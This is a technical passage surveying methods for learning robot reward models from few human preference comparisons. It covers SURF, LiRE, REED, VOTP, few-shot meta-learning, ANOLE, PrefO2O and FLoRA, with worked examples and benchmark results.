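A simpler way to handle near-ties is to let the teacher decline to choose. In B-Pref's quadruped experiments, scripted teachers that called close pairs equal or skipped poor ones produced better policies than the perfect teacher, which always named a winner. The perfect teacher's answers were all correct, so a correct label on a near-tie may be less useful for training the reward model than "equal".

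### Labels spent on old behavior

Late in training, PEBBLE's buffer still holds the robot's flailing from the first few minutes. Disagreement may well be high for those segments, but a robot that already walks gains little from comparisons between two falls. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem query–policy misalignment and illustrate it by training a point to cross a square to a goal, using PEBBLE and only eight labels. Uniform and disagreement selection usually picked segments from places that the current policy no longer visited, and the policy learned more slowly than when the pairs came from its latest attempts.

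Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Errors add up over future steps, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, so the error in the policy's predicted return is at most $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, plus the critic's own error. Reward errors for states and actions that the policy never visits do not affect this bound. However, the bound applies only to evaluating the current policy, and finding a better one may require knowing the reward for states and actions that the current policy does not visit.

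Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, draws pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It uses one reward network instead of three because it doesn't measure disagreement. Half of each batch used to train the policy and critic comes from those recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer, so the critic is also more accurate where the new labels apply.

All of the QPA tests used a perfect scripted teacher. With 100 labels on the walking biped, QPA reached a return of 803, against 389 for PEBBLE with disagreement selection and 949 for SAC trained on the true reward. With 1,000 labels on the running quadruped, QPA reached 496, PEBBLE 410 and SAC 660. Gains were smaller on the three Meta-World tasks, such as 84% success against 80% for opening a door, and standard deviations were as high as 43 points.

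These comparisons combine the effects of the selection rule and QPA's other changes, which include cutting each labeled pair into many shorter ones. To isolate the rule, Hu and colleagues added it alone to PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks, and returns rose considerably. They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's pairs from the whole buffer, in case old experience was useful, and performance fell. On-policy methods such as Christiano and colleagues' avoid the problem because they only have recent behavior to ask about. The remedy does not carry over directly to learning from a fixed dataset, which provides no new behavior.

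### Planning toward uncertainty that labels can reduce

The networks' spread is an imperfect measure of how much they would learn from a label. If labels are noisy, networks trained on different batches may disagree because they fit the noise differently. In UBP2, Nabail and colleagues treat ordinary ensemble disagreement as a mixture of *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is noise that remains regardless of the amount of data. For the reward model they instead use the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Like the information-gain formula, it subtracts the average entropy of the networks' separate predictions from the entropy of their pooled prediction, but with a different definition of entropy. The subtraction removes the noise that each network already predicts.

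UBP2's planner looks seven steps ahead on most tasks and searches for the action sequences with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward at each imagined step and $\mu^q$ is the predicted value of what follows the last step. The $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value, and training adjusts their weights $\lambda$ automatically. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again. RUNE's policy has to learn from experience which uncertain states are worth visiting, whereas UBP2 can search for them in imagined trajectories.

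UBP2 also uses an unusual score for pairs, the mean of the predictions $P_i$ plus their standard deviation. Pair A from the earlier example scores 0.83 and pair B 0.52. A pair for which all three networks predict 0.99 scores 0.99, so a comparison with a nearly certain answer ranks above one on which the networks disagree. The rule is meant to find informative pairs that include good behavior. It should also avoid many near-ties, but Nabail and colleagues used only simulated labels and did not test whether people find its pairs easier to judge.

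Separating noise from reducible uncertainty seems to have contributed little. Removing reward uncertainty from the planner lowered UBP2's average success on Meta-World only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Success was 74.3% without value uncertainty, 69.8% without dynamics uncertainty, and 69.3% without the selection rule. The dynamics term relies on ordinary ensemble disagreement. The simulated teacher also answered from the true reward, so the labels contained little noise to separate.

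Uncertainty was useful for exploration but was a poor indicator of danger. When Nabail and colleagues reversed its sign at test time so that the planner avoided uncertain futures, the success rate fell from 78% to 31% on opening a drawer and from 36% to 6% on sweeping an object into a hole.

UBP2 ranks candidate pairs from the whole buffer to reduce the chance of missing an informative one, while Hu and colleagues, who developed QPA, found that looking beyond recent trajectories wasted labels. UBP2's preference for high-reward segments may lead it to avoid the robot's clumsy early behavior, which would make the two findings compatible. The question is open because Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2's selection rule with disagreement and entropy but not with QPA's rule.

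### When random pairs do as well

Hu and colleagues point out that, in earlier work, elaborate selection rules often did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. Their own method partly returns to random selection, since it draws pairs at random from recent behavior without scoring them.

*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, compared uniform sampling with an entropy rule at a fixed budget and segment length. The rule chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. It improved modestly on uniform sampling, which already achieved most of the possible return without the extra computation.

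A scoring rule can also hurt performance. On Meta-World's Door Open task, UBP2 averaged 0.1% success over training with entropy selection, 69% with its own rule switched off, and 71% with that rule on. The rule made the biggest difference on Sweep Into, where it raised the average from 11% to 36%.

The experiments in *LEMUR* suggest that segment length deserves more attention than which segments to compare. At a fixed budget, how much behavior each comparison covered mattered significantly more than which segments the labeler saw. Lee and colleagues' test of segment length on PEBBLE's quadruped was consistent with this.

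## Getting more training signal from each label

Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps, while the robot's replay buffer may hold half a million. Better query selection only changes which 5,000 steps the labeler judges. Other methods train the reward model on unlabeled steps or infer several labels from each answer.

### Labels from the reward model itself

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model answer some of the questions. Their method, also called SURF, changes how PEBBLE trains its reward model and leaves the rest of PEBBLE alone. Each training step runs as follows:

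1. Draw a batch of labeled pairs, and four times as many unjudged pairs from the buffer.
2. Predict the winner of each unjudged pair. The prediction becomes a *pseudo-label*, a preference label that comes from the learner's own model.
3. Keep a pseudo-label only if the model gives its predicted winner a probability above a threshold $\tau$.
4. Trim the segments at random, and train on the real labels and the surviving pseudo-labels together.

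The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\Big[\ell(\sigma_l^0,\sigma_l^1,y) + \lambda\,\ell(\sigma_u^0,\sigma_u^1,\hat y)\,\mathbb 1(P_{\max} > \tau)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on one pair, $y$ is the teacher's answer, and $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label. $P_{\max}$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted winner. The last factor is 1 if that probability exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.99$, or 0.999 on three tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.99 requires a lead of $\log 99 = 4.6$ in total reward, about 0.09 per step over 50 steps.

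In this trimming, called *temporal cropping*, SURF takes a pair of 60-step segments, cuts both to the same random length between 45 and 55 steps, and chooses a separate starting point for each. One label therefore covers 1,441 pairs of crops, though these overlap heavily. The method assumes that the teacher would still prefer the same segment after losing up to a quarter of each clip. That may fail when the preference depended on a single moment, such as a block dropping into place in the last few steps.

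Park and colleagues tested SURF with a perfect scripted teacher and five runs per task, using 400 to 10,000 labels on six Meta-World tasks and 100 or 1,000 on three DMControl tasks. SURF beat PEBBLE on every task, and on four of the Meta-World tasks it matched SAC trained on the true reward. It matched SAC on the window-opening task with 400 labels, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. On the biped walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone and helped more together. Using seven unlabeled pairs per labeled pair instead of four made results slightly worse, perhaps because the model overfitted to its own pseudo-labels.

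### When the model is confidently wrong

The threshold removes pseudo-labels that the model is unsure about. It does nothing about mistakes that the model is sure about.

Suppose that, after a few labels, the model predicts with 99.5% probability that a person would prefer a clip of a robot sliding on its belly to a clip of it walking slowly upright. A person would actually choose the upright clip. If someone labels this pair, the loss is $-\log 0.005 = 5.3$, and a gradient of magnitude 0.995 narrows the gap between the clips' predicted scores. If nobody does, SURF labels the pair in favor of sliding, so the loss is 0.005 and a gradient of magnitude 0.005 widens the gap.

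That push is tiny, but SURF trains on cropped copies, and the model may be less certain about those. If it gives the same winner a probability of 90% on a crop, the gradient has magnitude 0.1 and still points in the wrong direction. Raising the reward for sliding also raises it for similar states, so more pairs with the same mistake can pass the threshold. Only a real label on similar behavior produces a gradient in the opposite direction.

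SURF therefore needs a *calibrated* model, one whose predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99 times in 100. A network trained on ten labels can usually fit them all perfectly, so a perfect fit is little evidence that its confidence on other pairs is justified.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested SURF with only ten labels. On two datasets of a simulated hopper, adding pseudo-labels to the ten labels lowered the policy's score from 36.5 to 9.3 and from 89.1 to 65.5, where 100 is expert performance. Luu and colleagues think the likely cause is confirmation bias, the self-reinforcement described above, but they did not measure how many pseudo-labels were wrong. SURF did help on all four of their Meta-World tasks. Their test was also harder for SURF than its original setting,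 because no new labels arrived during training to correct early mistakes.

### Ranking segments instead of pairing them

If a labeler prefers B to A and C to B, a program can infer that they prefer C to A without asking. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses this inference in a method called LiRE. The labeler still compares two clips at a time, choosing one or calling them equal, but the program arranges the clips in a ranked list.

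A binary search places each new segment in the ranked list. Suppose the list holds seven segments, A to G, from worst to best. The labeler first compares the new segment with D, in the middle. If the new segment is better, the labeler compares it with F, and if it is worse than F, with E. These three comparisons determine its order relative to all seven segments. If the labeler judges the new segment equal to one in the list, it joins that segment's group and the search stops.

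Placing a segment in a ranked list of $n$ by binary search takes at most $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ answers. Ranking eight segments therefore takes at most $1+2+2+3+3+3+3 = 17$ answers and yields $8 \times 7/2 = 28$ ordered pairs. Ranking 100 segments takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairs, or at least 8.6 pairs per answer. These pairs are less varied, though, because they draw on only 100 segments, while 573 answers about separate pairs could cover 1,146.

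Choi and colleagues kept some variety by starting a new list after every 100 answers. In their Meta-World experiments, each list held about 47 segments in nine groups of equally ranked segments, and each answer produced about 11 pairs. Ties were common enough that building the lists took fewer answers than in the worst case.

The inferred pairs add no information about the order, since the original answers already imply them, but they do change the spacing of the rewards. At the start of training, when all totals are equal, each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down with a gradient of magnitude 0.5. In a ranked list of eight, the best segment wins seven pairs and receives a total push of 3.5, the next receives 2.5, and so on down to −3.5. With separate pairs, every winner receives 0.5, however good it is.

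LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a plain ratio, $P = R_1/(R_1+R_2)$, and forces all rewards to be positive. Fitting the ratio to the same labels amounts to exponentiating the reward totals Bradley–Terry would have found. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the gaps between the best segments widen.

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE with *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no further practice. They built their own dataset because some of D4RL's barely need a reward. These are average success rates over eight Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted labels:

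| | Bradley–Terry formula | Ratio formula |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 40% | 54% |
| Ranked lists | 46% | 75% |

Ranking alone added only six points, and most of the gain came from combining the two changes. The size of the ranking gain depended partly on how long the reward model trained. With 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, separate pairs reached 57% and ranked lists reached 75%, both using the Bradley–Terry formula, so ranking alone added 18 points. Part of LiRE's advantage in the main comparison therefore came from comparing it with a reward model that had not finished training.

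LiRE still appears to need far fewer labels than separate pairs. In the main setup, it averaged 66% with 200 labels, while separate pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula averaged 44% with 1,000. One of the researchers also answered 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. With the ratio formula, ranked lists led to 91% success and separate pairs to 43%. This test covered only one task and one labeler, who knew the method.

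### When answers are inconsistent

LiRE assumes *transitivity*: if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A, and if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. People can violate both rules. A labeler might prefer gait B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is smoother, and A to C because it looks more natural.

Suppose a labeler prefers segment A to C, C to B, and B to A. If B and C are already in the list when A arrives, the search compares A only with B and places A at the bottom, so the list wrongly ranks C above A. If A and C come first, the search compares B only with C and places B at the bottom, so the list wrongly ranks A above B. The result depends on the order in which the segments arrived, and the labeler never makes the comparison that would reveal the contradiction. A reward model trained on separate pairs can't represent the cycle either, because it gives each segment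 a single total reward, but its training data would at least contain the conflict.

The rule for ties fails more easily. Choi and colleagues' scripted teacher calls two segments equal if their true total rewards differ by less than 12.5, so it treats 100 and 110 as equal, and also 110 and 120. LiRE can put all three in one group, although the teacher would prefer 120 to 100. When Choi and colleagues raised the tie threshold, LiRE's advantage shrank, and on one task it disappeared.

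A wrong answer can also produce several wrong labels in a ranked list, whereas it produces only one on a separate pair. Suppose the new segment is better than all seven in the list, but the labeler gets the first comparison wrong. Even if the next two answers are correct, the segment lands between C and D, and four of its seven inferred labels are wrong.

LiRE withstood random mistakes well. When both methods used the ratio formula, LiRE with 30% of its answers flipped still did better on a lever-pulling task than separate pairs with no mistakes. Each segment appears in many pairs, so the correct labels probably outweigh the wrong ones. The same does not hold for consistent disagreement, because errors from a labeler whose criteria shift do not average out.

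### Learning the dynamics from unlabeled steps

The buffer records what followed each action, and a network can learn from these records without a labeler. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* does this with a method called REED. REED's reward network first turns the state and action into a vector, $z$. One linear layer uses $z$ to predict a compressed version of the next state, and another turns $z$ into a reward.

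Before each round of questions, REED trains its next-state predictor on the whole buffer, copies the shared layers into the reward model, and fits the reward model to the labels. If two different motor commands both tip the robot over, the shared layers should give them similar vectors, so a label against one should also lower the predicted reward for the other.

There are two versions. The *distillation* version makes the predicted next state point in the same direction as the real one. The *contrastive* version trains the network to pick out the real next state from a batch of others. This table gives returns averaged over training, as a share of SAC's on the true reward, with a perfect scripted teacher and ten runs:

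| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | SURF, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped walk | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah run | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The paper claims a tenfold reduction in labels, but only the quadruped result with distillation clearly supports that. On the walker, PEBBLE scored 0.52 with 200 labels and 0.74 with 500, so REED's 0.66 with 50 labels suggests a four- to tenfold reduction. The abstract reports 83% for REED on the quadruped with 50 labels, but the paper's main results table lists that figure under MRN.

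REED's benefit on locomotion seems to come from predicting the next state. A control version instead learned to match images to altered copies of themselves. On the walking biped task with camera images and 50 labels, the control scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while the two REED versions scored 0.18 and 0.28.

REED's results are less favorable on Meta-World. Consecutive observations there are so similar that the distillation version often collapsed, learning to give every state nearly the same vector, which makes the next state's vector trivial to predict. The contrastive version avoided this and raised PEBBLE's score on button pressing from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels. But REED also uses a redesigned reward network, and that network scored 0.58 without any next-state training. The paper concludes that the redesign makes no meaningful difference, which fits its locomotion results better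 than its Meta-World results.

### Spreading ten labels over a video dataset

SURF takes its pseudo-labels from the model it is training, so the labels repeat that model's mistakes. Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, takes them from a separate network already trained on videos of everyday human activities. The network turns each robot clip into a vector, and clips that look alike should have similar vectors.

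The method then compares unjudged clips with labeled ones through *optimal transport*, the problem of moving material from one set of places to another with the least total travel distance. Ten labeled pairs give 20 labeled clips, and each holds a pile of sand weighing 1/20. Two unjudged clips, $a$ and $b$, are holes that each take half the sand. The distance a grain travels is the distance between the vectors of its labeled clip and its unjudged clip. The solution is a table $\mu$, where $\mu_{ib}$ is the amount of sand that goes from labeled clip $i$ to $b$.

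For one unjudged pair at a time, as in the experiments, and with no ties among the labels, Luu and colleagues' score simplifies to

$$S = 2\sum_k \big(\mu_{w_k b} - \mu_{l_k b}\big)$$

where $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the winner and loser of labeled pair $k$. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when $b$ receives more sand from winners than from losers. Suppose there is one labeled pair, so each pile weighs 0.5. If the winner sends 0.4 to $b$ and the loser sends 0.1, the score is $2(0.4-0.1) = 0.6$. VOTP labels $b$ as the better clip if the score exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.35 and 0.45 on Meta-World, and discards pairs that score too close to zero.

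Because each target receives exactly half the total mass, the score depends on which of the two clips is more similar to the preferred clips, even if neither is very similar. In tests, this worked better than copying the label of the most similar labeled pair or averaging labels weighted by similarity.

Luu and colleagues used ten labels to infer preferences for 10,000 unlabeled pairs on locomotion datasets and 50,000 on Meta-World. They trained the same kind of reward model and offline policy for each method below. Results are normalized scores for the hopper and walker and success rates for the arm tasks. "All labels" means that a scripted teacher also labeled the otherwise unlabeled pairs.

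| Dataset | Ten labels only | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Hopper, expert mix | 89.1 | 65.5 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Walker, replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Walker, expert mix | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.7 | 108.1 | 109.6 |
| Door Open | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| Drawer Open | 36.0 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
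| Plate Slide | 15.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| Sweep Into | 36.0 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

On the locomotion datasets, VOTP's ten labels were about as useful as thousands. Its lead over LiRE comes mainly from Plate Slide and the hopper's replay data, the only dataset with human labels. Elsewhere the two methods are close, with standard deviations of up to 16 points. LiRE's result is a little surprising because ten answers guarantee a ranking of only five segments, which yields ten pairs. Unless there were many ties, LiRE had hardly any extra pairs to learn from.

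VOTP also kept working when the unlabeled clips had different lighting, textures or backgrounds from the labeled ones. Across two tasks, average success was 74% to 82% under these changes and 78% without them. Luu and colleagues also report gains on a real robot arm with five to ten human labels.

### Comparing what the methods assume

These methods need fewer labels because they assume something that labels would otherwise have to establish. Checking SURF's assumption directly would take many labels. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its pseudo-labels are wrong, someone would have to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes. That is three times the label budget in some of SURF's experiments. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE also shrinks with imperfect teachers. In the REED experiments, SURF scored 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53, averaged over tasks, budgets and four of B-Pref's scripted teachers,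 some of which make mistakes. Contrastive REED scored 0.68.

LiRE's assumption is easier to check, since asking the labeler a few of the inferred comparisons directly would show how often their answers disagree with the list. But each question in LiRE depends on the previous answer, so several people cannot work on the same list at once. SURF does not have this limitation.

REED and VOTP depend on structure in the data, some of which an engineer can check for before collecting labels. In REED's Meta-World data, observations had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction), a sign that distillation might collapse. VOTP requires similar-looking clips to deserve similar judgments. That requirement fails if the camera angle is misleading, as it was for OpenAI's simulated hand.

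The methods draw on different sources of information, so in principle they could be combined. Luu and colleagues expect VOTP to work with ranked lists and with better query selection. When Choi and colleagues added disagreement-based selection to LiRE, success rose on two tasks and fell on a third. They suspect this selection method picked too many similar segments that were hard to tell apart, the problem Mu and colleagues had described for ordinary pairs.

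## Reusing earlier tasks to learn a new reward from few comparisons

Most of the methods so far begin each new task with an untrained reward model. A robot that has learned to close windows and drawers needs a fresh set of labels to learn to close a door, although all three tasks require the hand to reach the object before moving it. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first train the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, so that a small number of labels can adapt it to a new one.

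### A starting point that adapts quickly

Hejna and Sadigh train a reward model on the old tasks with *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which looks for weights that fit a task well after a little more training on it. The simplest alternative would be to train one reward model on all the old tasks together and continue training it on the new one. This finds the weights that fit the old tasks best on average, but a few more training steps may not change them enough to fit a new task.

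Let $\psi$ be the reward model's weights, $\mathcal D_i$ the comparisons from old task $i$, and $\mathcal L$ the usual cross-entropy loss. The inner update takes a trial step toward fitting one task:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal L(\psi, \mathcal D_i)$$

The outer update then changes the shared starting point to lower the loss that remains after those trial steps:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal L(\psi_i', \mathcal D_i)$$

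Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two steps. Suppose the model has a single weight and there are two old tasks. Task A's loss is $\psi^2/2$, which is lowest at 0. Task B's loss is $9(\psi-10)^2/2$, which is lowest at 10 and much steeper. Training on both losses together gives a weight of 9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one inner step from there moves the weight to 8.1 for task A, still far from 0, and to 9.9 for task B.

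MAML settles at a weight of 1 instead. One step on task A moves it to 0.9, while one step on task B moves it to 9.1 because task B's loss is so steep. A weight of 1 fits task B badly at first, but after one step the combined loss is 4.05, compared with 32.85 when starting from 9.

If the data from old tasks include rewards, a program can generate comparisons for those tasks by adding up the rewards over each segment and choosing the segment with the higher total. If only the old policies are available, it can choose behavior from task $i$'s own policy over behavior from the other tasks' policies. Hejna and Sadigh used stored rewards in their experiments.

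On the new task, labels arrive in sessions, as in PEBBLE. After each session, the program discards the adapted weights and adapts the pre-trained $\psi$ again to all the labels so far. MAML trains $\psi$ so that a few gradient steps improve it substantially on a new task, and the previous session's weights lack that property. Those weights were also fit to labels collected before the robot's behavior changed.

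### One twentieth of the labels, after 1.5 million others

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others, with a scripted teacher and five runs per task. The label budgets were 200 for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Each budget was one twentieth of PEBBLE's largest for the same task.

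The few-shot method matched the final success rate of SAC trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned no useful policy from equally few comparisons. A version of the few-shot method that started from the pre-trained weights but did not return to them after each session generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

The factor of 20 depends on comparing against PEBBLE's largest label budgets. For closing a window, that budget was 4,000 labels, but in the RUNE experiments PEBBLE reached 86% success on this task with 500. The few-shot method used 200 labels, which is only 2.5 times fewer than 500.

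The earlier tasks also needed labels. Each of the ten had 25 variations, such as different object positions, and each variation had 6,000 comparisons, for 1.5 million in all. A program answered them using the ground-truth rewards. People working as fast as the labelers in Christiano and colleagues' study would have needed at least 1,250 hours.

### Teaching by hand, and a prior that got in the way

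These budgets were small enough for a person to do the labeling. An early problem was that pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement often looked identical to people, for reasons Mu and colleagues later analyzed. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip a pair, though skips still counted toward the budget, and chose half of the Meta-World pairs at random. They also let the policy train longer between sessions.

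One person, who knew both the benchmarks and preference-based learning, gave 36 to 100 answers per policy on four simulated tasks. Each task took between 22 minutes and an hour, including policy training. In the two tasks that required reaching a hidden goal, the few-shot policies got closer to it than PEBBLE's. PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window.

The pre-trained reward also made the questions easier to answer on the Meta-World tasks, because it led the arm to move toward the objects. Late in training on the window task, the few-shot method showed the user a closed window and an open one to choose between, while PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

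Experience from earlier tasks can interfere with learning a new one, as it did in Door Close. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made real progress on this task. The pre-trained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh say that pre-training over-regularized the reward model, meaning that the labels could not move it far enough from what it had learned from the old tasks. They also expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the old ones, but they did not test this.

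Four users, all familiar with robot learning or preference-based learning, each gave 48 answers per method on a simulated reaching task. The few-shot method did better than PEBBLE for every user, but its performance fell when a user's answers agreed with the ground-truth reward less than 75% of the time.

### On a real arm

For the physical test, Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation with synthetic labels and ran them on a Franka arm. The arm had to move its hand, or push a block 5 cm across, to a goal that only the learned reward conveyed. The budgets were 200 labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The table gives the final distance to the goal in centimeters:

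| Task | Few-shot | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, goal 1 | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Reach, goal 2 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Push, goal 1 | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 | 5 |
| Push, goal 2 | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 | 5 |

The few-shot method ended closer to the goal in all four cases, but its average distance never met the researchers' definition of success. Both methods did better on the second pushing goal, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

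### Working out which task the person has in mind

The few-shot method still has to train a policy for each new task. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training one policy on many related tasks in advance. Its method, ANOLE, gives the policy an extra input $z$, a list of five numbers that represents the task. Adapting to a new task then means finding the right $z$.

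ANOLE also trains a network that predicts, for any $z$, which of two segments someone with that task in mind would prefer. For a new task, it draws a pool of candidate values of $z$ and asks questions that narrow the pool down, like a game of twenty questions in which some answers may be wrong. Mathematicians call this the Rényi–Ulam game. ANOLE borrows a measure of the remaining uncertainty from it, called Berlekamp's volume:

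$$\text{vol}(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-m(z)} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

Here $K$ is the total number of questions, $k$ the number already answered, $E$ the number of wrong answers to tolerate, and $m(z)$ the number of answers so far that contradict $z$. The formula counts the ways the remaining answers could include mistakes while $z$ is still the true task. Candidates with more than $E$ contradictions have a volume of zero.

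With ten questions and up to two mistakes allowed, each candidate starts with a volume of $1+10+45=56$. ANOLE uses 18 candidates, the most that ten ideal questions could narrow down to one, so their total volume is 1,008. After the first answer, a candidate that agrees with it has a volume of $1+9+36=46$, and one that disagrees has $1+9=10$. If nine candidates predict each answer, the total falls to 504 whichever answer the person gives. If the split is 12 to 6, it falls to 612 or 396, depending on the answer. ANOLE scores 100 random pairs from stored experience and asks about the one with the smallest worst-case total. After the last question, it picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers.

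Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated locomotion benchmarks in which the target direction, speed or location varied. ANOLE could ask ten questions per task, which a program answered incorrectly 20% of the time. It did better than asking random questions, and better than a neural network trained to infer the task directly from labeled pairs.

It also beat a greedy search that chose each question without considering candidates that any earlier answer had contradicted. The greedy search did equally well when no answers were wrong, so the gain comes from tolerating wrong answers. That tolerance is limited, because at a 20% error rate, three or more of ten answers are wrong about a third of the time.

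A human participant made fewer mistakes (6.2%) after being given the goal and shown the paths as simple two-dimensional drawings. Ren and colleagues report these human results only for ANOLE, so it's unclear how the other methods would have done with the same person.

ANOLE assumes that the robot's body and surroundings behave as they did in training and only the goal changes. It draws its candidates from near the training tasks, so it cannot find a very different goal however many comparisons it gets. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) develops the same idea with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network takes preferences between actions as part of its input and adjusts its behavior to match them.

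### Fewer old labels and no new ones

The few-shot method used 1.5 million comparisons, which matters when the old tasks have no ground-truth rewards. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested the few-shot method with 100 human labels on each old task (there were usually three) and 100 more on the new task. The method performed poorly throughout. The paper's own method, also called PrefO2O, uses the same labels from the old tasks and none from the new task.

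PrefO2O turns each segment into a vector and represents a pair of segments by the difference between their vectors. Training pushes these differences to have similar averages and spreads across tasks, while keeping the information about which segment was preferred. When the robot practices the new task, the method matches its unlabeled pairs to labeled pairs from earlier tasks using optimal transport, which VOTP used to copy labels within one task. It then gives each new pair the label with the most weight among its matches.

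A matched label counts for less when the matches disagree or when the new pair looks unlike anything in the old data. For example, if 80% of the matches' weight favors the first segment, the first factor is 0.8. If the network's error in reconstructing the pair is twice the average for old pairs, the second factor is $e^{-2} = 0.14$. Multiplying the two, the label counts 0.11 times as much as a fully trusted one.

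Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or beat methods that learned from ground-truth labels or rewards on simulated arm and walking tasks. Success rates fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the old tasks came from a different robot. When policies trained in simulation were tested on a Kinova arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions instead of learned vectors, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at pick-and-place.

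These results are surprising because someone has to specify the goal. In one test, the new task was opening a door, and the old tasks were closing a drawer, closing a window, pressing a button and sweeping. A robot could learn from the old labels to approach objects directly and move smoothly, and the learned vectors did reflect those qualities. It could hardly learn from those labels that this door should end up open, unless its observations included a clue such as the target position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences based on something absent from all the old tasks remain an open problem.

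### Changing the style without losing the task

Sometimes a robot can already do a task and a person only wants it done differently. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) used 200 synthetic labels to teach a robot that could already close a drawer to push from the right-hand side. Ordinary fine-tuning of the reward model left high rewards only in a small region on that side. A policy trained on that reward may push the table from the right and leave the drawer open. They call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

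FLoRA keeps the old weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. It changes a layer's weight matrix from $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W$ has 65,536 weights, while $B$ with 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows have 8,192 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until training begins.

Marta and colleagues tested six simulated tasks, each with two label budgets between 20 and 400, using a scripted teacher that was wrong about 10% of the time. FLoRA kept a higher return on the original task than ordinary further training in all 12 settings. It scored higher on the new style in only eight, so protecting the old task sometimes meant learning less of the new preference.

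Marta and colleagues also taught Spot, a four-legged robot, to stay on one side of the person it was following. Spot succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA and in 10% with ordinary fine-tuning. SURF reached 75%, but it had near-collisions in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA. A program labeled the comparisons, but the researchers saw no difference when they labeled them themselves.

### Reward models trained on many robots

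A larger collection of old tasks should make it more likely that a new task resembles one of them. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, plus some videos of people. The model builds on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and takes a video and a written instruction as input. The instruction specifies the goal, which PrefO2O's old labels cannot do.

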